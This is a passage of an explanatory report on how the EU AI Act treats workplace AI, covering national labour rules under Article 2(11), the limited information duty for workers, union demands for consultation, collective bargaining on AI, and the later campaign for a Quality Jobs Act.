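*Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) explains that national market surveillance authorities enforce the bans. For the first eighteen months, these authorities had limited means of enforcing them. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), dated 20 May, noted that the rules on enforcement would apply only from 2 August 2026 and that member states were still designating their authorities.

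The Commission also reviewed whether the list of bans needed changing. Most member states that took part saw no need, largely because they had no enforcement experience to judge by. In a public consultation with 547 responses, just over 10% of respondents proposed further bans, and several wanted to prohibit emotion recognition in sensitive areas such as migration. The Commission declined to add any for the time being, citing a lack of evidence that the high-risk rules would be inadequate to protect people. Those rules had not yet started to apply, so little such evidence could exist.

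The AI Omnibus added two other practices to the list of bans, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, but it did not widen the ban on emotion recognition.

Technology companies are still interested in emotion recognition at work. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) reports that in recent years Microsoft has filed a patent for recording body language and expressions in meetings, and Amazon has filed one for tracking emotions by voice. The patents may not lead to products, and either company could still sell such a tool outside the EU. Inside the EU, a tool based on Amazon's patent would be lawful in a contact centre if it analysed only the customers' voices.

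## Stronger national rules and the missing right to consultation

An EU regulation applies directly in every member state and prevails over national laws that conflict with it. The Commission based the AI Act mainly on the EU's power to remove barriers in the single market. A national law that keeps employers from using certain software can be such a barrier, even if it is meant to protect staff. The first recital of the 2021 proposal allowed member states to restrict the development, sale or use of AI systems only where the regulation explicitly authorised them to. The proposal did not mention labour law as an exception.

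### The fear of a ceiling

UNI Europa wrote in June 2021 that the regulation "must not override national laws that provide more protection", and gave Spain and Germany as examples. Spain had just obliged companies to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions. Germany's co-determination system goes further. An employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that monitors behaviour or performance, and an arbitration body decides if they cannot agree. If a supermarket chain wanted to score its customer service agents by the length of their calls, a Spanish works council could find out how the program calculates the scores, while a German one could hold up the program until the employer accepted limits on it.

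The labour lawyer Valerio De Stefano had set out the legal argument in April 2021 in *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, published by Wolters Kluwer. He thought the Commission assumed that employers may use any workplace system that meets the regulation's procedural requirements. Several member states ban or severely limit technology that monitors workers, and their laws often require employers to involve unions or works councils before using it. De Stefano warned that if the regulation prevailed over these laws, it would be a "ceiling" for labour protection instead of a "floor" and could lead to widespread deregulation. UNI Europa's paper has the same Spanish example, warning about deregulation and phrase "tech-enabled surveillance", so the federation probably took the argument from him, directly or through another union.

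It is hard to tell how great the danger was. Under another recital of the proposal, classifying a system as high-risk did not make its use lawful under national law. But this recital covered only national law compatible with EU law, and nobody could be sure a works council's veto over AI was compatible until a court ruled on it.

### What Article 2(11) permits

In its position of June 2023, Parliament added an opening clause, which lets member states keep or adopt different rules. Negotiators kept the clause, and it became Article 2(11). UNI Europa had asked for such a safeguard two years earlier, but there is no public evidence that Parliament took the clause from UNI Europa's paper. industriAll Europe counted the clause among the improvements on earlier drafts.

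The clause is a single sentence, most of which appears in Wolters Kluwer's *The EU’s AI Act*. Its parts do different work:

- The Act "does not preclude" stronger rules. Governments may pass them but have no duty to, and a government that already has them may repeal them.
- The permission extends to the EU as well as the member states, which leaves room for a later EU law on AI at work.
- "Maintaining or introducing" covers laws that already existed, such as Spain's and Germany's, and laws that a parliament has yet to write.
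- The rules must be "more favourable to workers" in protecting their rights. If a law gave workers more information but weakened some other safeguard, a court would have to weigh one against the other. It is also unclear whether job applicants count as workers here.
- The rules must concern "the use of AI systems by employers". This is probably the most important limit, because much of the Act regulates the companies that make and sell the systems.
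- Member states may also encourage or allow collective agreements that are more favourable to workers.

Nothing in the clause limits it to high-risk systems, so a country can also regulate workplace software that escapes the Act's special duties.

### Two national laws under the clause

Two imaginary laws help to show where the limits lie. The conclusions about both are inferences from the wording of the Act.

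A national law requiring the works council's consent before an employer may monitor staff with an algorithm would almost certainly be compatible with the Act. It would regulate how employers use the software and give workers more protection than the Act does. The maker of a call-time monitor might complain that it was losing customers because of works councils, but Article 2(11) provides the explicit authorisation that the first recital requires. The company could still offer the monitor for sale in that country.

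Now suppose the country requires an outside body to certify HR software before anyone may sell it. Workers might benefit just as much, because an independent check could catch a CV ranker that discriminates. But under the Act, the provider of a CV ranker assesses it without an outside body and may then sell it throughout the EU, so a national certificate would add a condition that the Act doesn't impose. Article 2(11) would probably not permit this, because it mentions only use by employers and this law regulates sellers.

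The government could instead forbid employers to use uncertified HR software, which would fit the wording of the clause better. But nobody would then buy an uncertified product, so a court might treat the law as, in effect, a rule on sales. A member state that wants outside assessment, as UNI Europa does, therefore cannot safely assume that Article 2(11) allows it to act alone.

### From consultation to information

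Article 2(11) grants workers no new right. In a country with few works councils and no law on workplace algorithms, the clause gives cashiers no additional say over the software that plans their shifts.

UNI Europa had asked for the Act to protect existing rights and to add information, consultation and participation to its "mandatory compliance obligations". An employer that only has to inform workers can announce a decision it has already made. Consultation requires it to discuss the workers' views with their representatives, although it may still go ahead against their wishes. UNI Europa took participation to mean involving unions in designing, developing and introducing a system. The Commission's proposal only encouraged companies to involve stakeholders through voluntary codes, which UNI Europa considered too weak.

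Parliament's 2023 position would have required employers, before using a high-risk system at work, to consult workers' representatives with the aim of reaching an agreement and to inform the employees affected. The final Article 26(7) requires employers only to tell workers' representatives and the affected workers, before they start using a high-risk system, that the workers will be subject to it. Consultation appears only in Recital 92, which leaves existing duties to consult intact but creates no new ones.

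Article 26(7) would require the supermarket to tell the contact centre's agents that the monitor will score their calls. The supermarket would not have to discuss the call-time target, let alone negotiate it as UNI Europa had wanted. Nor would it have to give union representatives all technical information about the tool and its results broken down by gender, age, ethnicity and regional accent, which the federation had requested so that they could check for bias. The duty to inform starts only in December 2027, and it does not apply if the provider successfully claims the exemption in Article 6(3).

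Lawmakers may have dropped consultation partly for legal reasons. The EU treaties cover worker consultation under social policy, whereas the AI Act is based on the treaty rules for the single market and data protection. Recital 92 describes even the right to information as ancillary to the protection of fundamental rights, which suggests that lawmakers felt they had to justify it. Governments may also simply have opposed a duty to consult.

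Many workers do have a right to consultation under Directive 2002/14/EC, the EU's general law on informing and consulting employees. It requires employers to consult on decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in work organisation or contracts. Each member state chooses whether to apply it to companies with at least 50 employees or to establishments with at least 20. The word "substantial" weakens this right, because an employer such as a supermarket can argue that new shift-planning software changes very little if it already had a rota.

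Some labour lawyers doubt that consultation would be enough. In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue that workers who learn of a system shortly before its installation have no real influence, and that collective bargaining should cover both its design and its introduction. They also cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. Three firms in a country with strong works councils are a narrow basis for a European rule, but the result counts against the idea that consultation must make new technology less productive.

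### Board seats, appeals and AI literacy

The European AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, so unions did not get the seats UNI Europa had wanted. They may get seats on the Advisory Forum, which gives the Board and the Commission technical advice. Wolters Kluwer lists social partners among the groups the Forum should include, along with industry, small companies, academia and civil society. Employers' organisations are social partners too, so this does not guarantee unions a seat. Unions can also help draft technical standards for high-risk systems through the ETUC, but they have no vote.

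The federation also complained that the proposal gave people no right to contest an algorithm's decision or to obtain human oversight of it. The final Act partly addressed this. Article 85 lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and Article 86 gives people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to an explanation from the deployer. A rejected applicant could ask what part the CV ranker played, but the Act would not require the supermarket to reconsider. The GDPR gives people the right to contest a decision and have a human review it, but only if the decision was fully automated.

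A collective agreement can fill this gap. Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes a 2024 agreement between the Danish cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F. Under the agreement, Hilfr takes full responsibility for its algorithms' decisions and must explain and justify them. Workers can challenge the decisions through Denmark's labour dispute system.

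On AI literacy, UNI Europa wanted employers to ensure that workers know which AI systems their workplace uses and how these affect their data and the organisation of work. Article 4, which took effect in February 2025, required providers and deployers to take measures so that people who operate AI systems for them understand the technology well enough. That would include a call-centre team leader who reads agents' scores, but not necessarily the agents themselves. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop this duty. Instead, the Commission and the member states would encourage companies to act. The AI Omnibus then amended Article 4 in 2026.

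### The verdict of March 2024

Parliament gave the AI Act its final approval on 13 March 2024. Two days later, in a statement published by UNI Europa (2024), Roethig described the Act and the Platform Work Directive together as "a step in the right direction". The directive regulates algorithmic management for people who work through digital platforms and, unlike the AI Act, has rules on consulting them. His praise is therefore weak evidence of what he thought of the AI Act alone. He added that the next Commission must "deliver an AI Act for the workplace" and that workers needed a real say through stronger collective bargaining.

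The statement accompanied a survey of 148 representatives of UNI Europa's member unions in 32 countries. According to the federation, 42% of the unions were bargaining on AI, and one fifth already had a collective agreement that addressed it. Eurofound describes the 42% more loosely, as unions engaged in "some social dialogue discussions or negotiations". Among those that bargained, 27% said AI affected working time most, while 22% each named training and workload. The figures are only a rough guide, because the sample averages fewer than five people per country and unions with something to report may have been more likely to answer.

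On the day of Parliament's vote, UNI Europa agreed a joint declaration on AI with the European Banking Federation. Unions and employers in Belgian banking and insurance referred to that declaration, and to an earlier one for insurance, in their own talks in 2024. They also referred to a Belgian collective agreement of 1983, which requires more of employers than Article 26(7) of the AI Act does. Under the 1983 agreement, an employer who invests in new technology with significant collective consequences must explain the investment in writing and consult employee representatives about its social effects.

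An author from UNI Europa argued in IPS Journal in 2025 that bargaining can keep up with AI better than legislation can. The examples included German actors, who had negotiated rules on consent and payment for the use of generative AI, and Italian customer service workers, whose agreement regulates trials of a tool called Agent Assist. The author also wrote that the AI Act "doesn't even regulate the effects of AI in the workplace", but the Act bans emotion recognition at work and sets rules for high-risk AI in employment.

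The speed of bargaining does not help workers whose employers refuse to negotiate. Four fifths of the unions in the survey had no agreement on AI. In Spain, where unions and employers have been relatively active, only 110 of 1,773 collective agreements in 2023 regulated the introduction of new technology of any kind, according to official statistics cited by Eurofound. The UNI Europa author accepted that bargaining needs legal support, and wanted the Commission to require bargaining where necessary and, when spending public money, to favour companies that respect collective agreements.

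### The employers' reply

Employers argued that the EU already had enough law. In January 2025 the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body that includes employers, unions and civil society groups, debated an opinion on AI at work. The draft called for a specific EU law to strengthen social dialogue on the subject. Members of the Employers' Group proposed replacing the entire text with their own.

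In this counter-opinion in *Pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Ardhe, Blijlevens and colleagues (2025) counted 116 pieces of legislation in the EU's digital agenda and called the existing rules on AI in working life "comprehensive and sufficient". They wanted the EU to implement and enforce these rules, and argued that changing the framework before it took effect would send a very negative message about investment in AI and contradict the EU's promise to cut reporting requirements by 25%. They supported social dialogue, but within current law and national practice.

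The European Economic and Social Committee rejected the counter-opinion by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions, according to its *Pro-worker AI*. Its rules still required it to append the text to the adopted opinion, because more than a quarter of the votes cast were in favour.

The employers had a good point about timing, since the high-risk duties had not started and nobody could know how well they would work. But Article 26(7) only requires employers to inform workers, so even full compliance with it would not give workers a right to consultation. The case for relying on existing law is stronger where the 2002 directive applies, and there the dispute is about which changes are substantial enough to require consultation.

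### The campaign for a workplace law

Parliament took up that dispute on 17 December 2025, when it asked the Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work* (2025) reports a vote of 451 to 45, with 153 abstentions. Parliament's resolution, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), would treat new or updated systems as substantial changes if they directly affect pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. Employers would then have to consult under the 2002 directive.

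Under the AI Act, the supermarket must inform its cashiers about the rota planner only if the planner is high-risk. Parliament's plan would require consultation whatever the risk category, because the planner affects working time. Parliament also wanted employers to explain in writing what a system does, which data it collects and how humans oversee it. However, the consultation would take place under the 2002 directive, so workers in the smallest companies would probably still have no right to it.

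Parliament cannot propose EU laws, so the resolution does not bind the Commission. The resolution also asked that the Commission first carry out an impact assessment and test the effects on competitiveness and small companies. The Commission replied by letter on 10 March 2026, according to its *Quality in employment and working conditions* (2026).

Such rules would most likely come through the Quality Jobs Act, a broader initiative on working conditions that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced in September 2025. When the first consultation of unions and employers opened that December, Agence Europe described the act as a possible package of measures, not all of them legislative. The second consultation ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026), it covered algorithmic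 management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement.

The ETUC welcomed the choice of subjects but found the proposals not ambitious enough and insisted on binding legislation. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) reports that BusinessEurope, the main employers' federation, warned that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness.

UNI Europa still wants a law for all sectors. Its director of politics and EU affairs, David Espinosa Gutiérrez, argued for one in *Algorithmic management is already part of everyday working life* (2026), published by Finunions, the Finnish unions' office in Brussels. He said that the Platform Work Directive gives platform workers good safeguards, but that algorithmic management affects a much wider group. He also wanted employers to involve workers before introducing a system, because unions cannot negotiate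 over software they know nothing about.

As of 30 November 2026, the Commission had not adopted the Quality Jobs Act. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu hoped it would do so in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the Council would then have to approve any binding rules in it.
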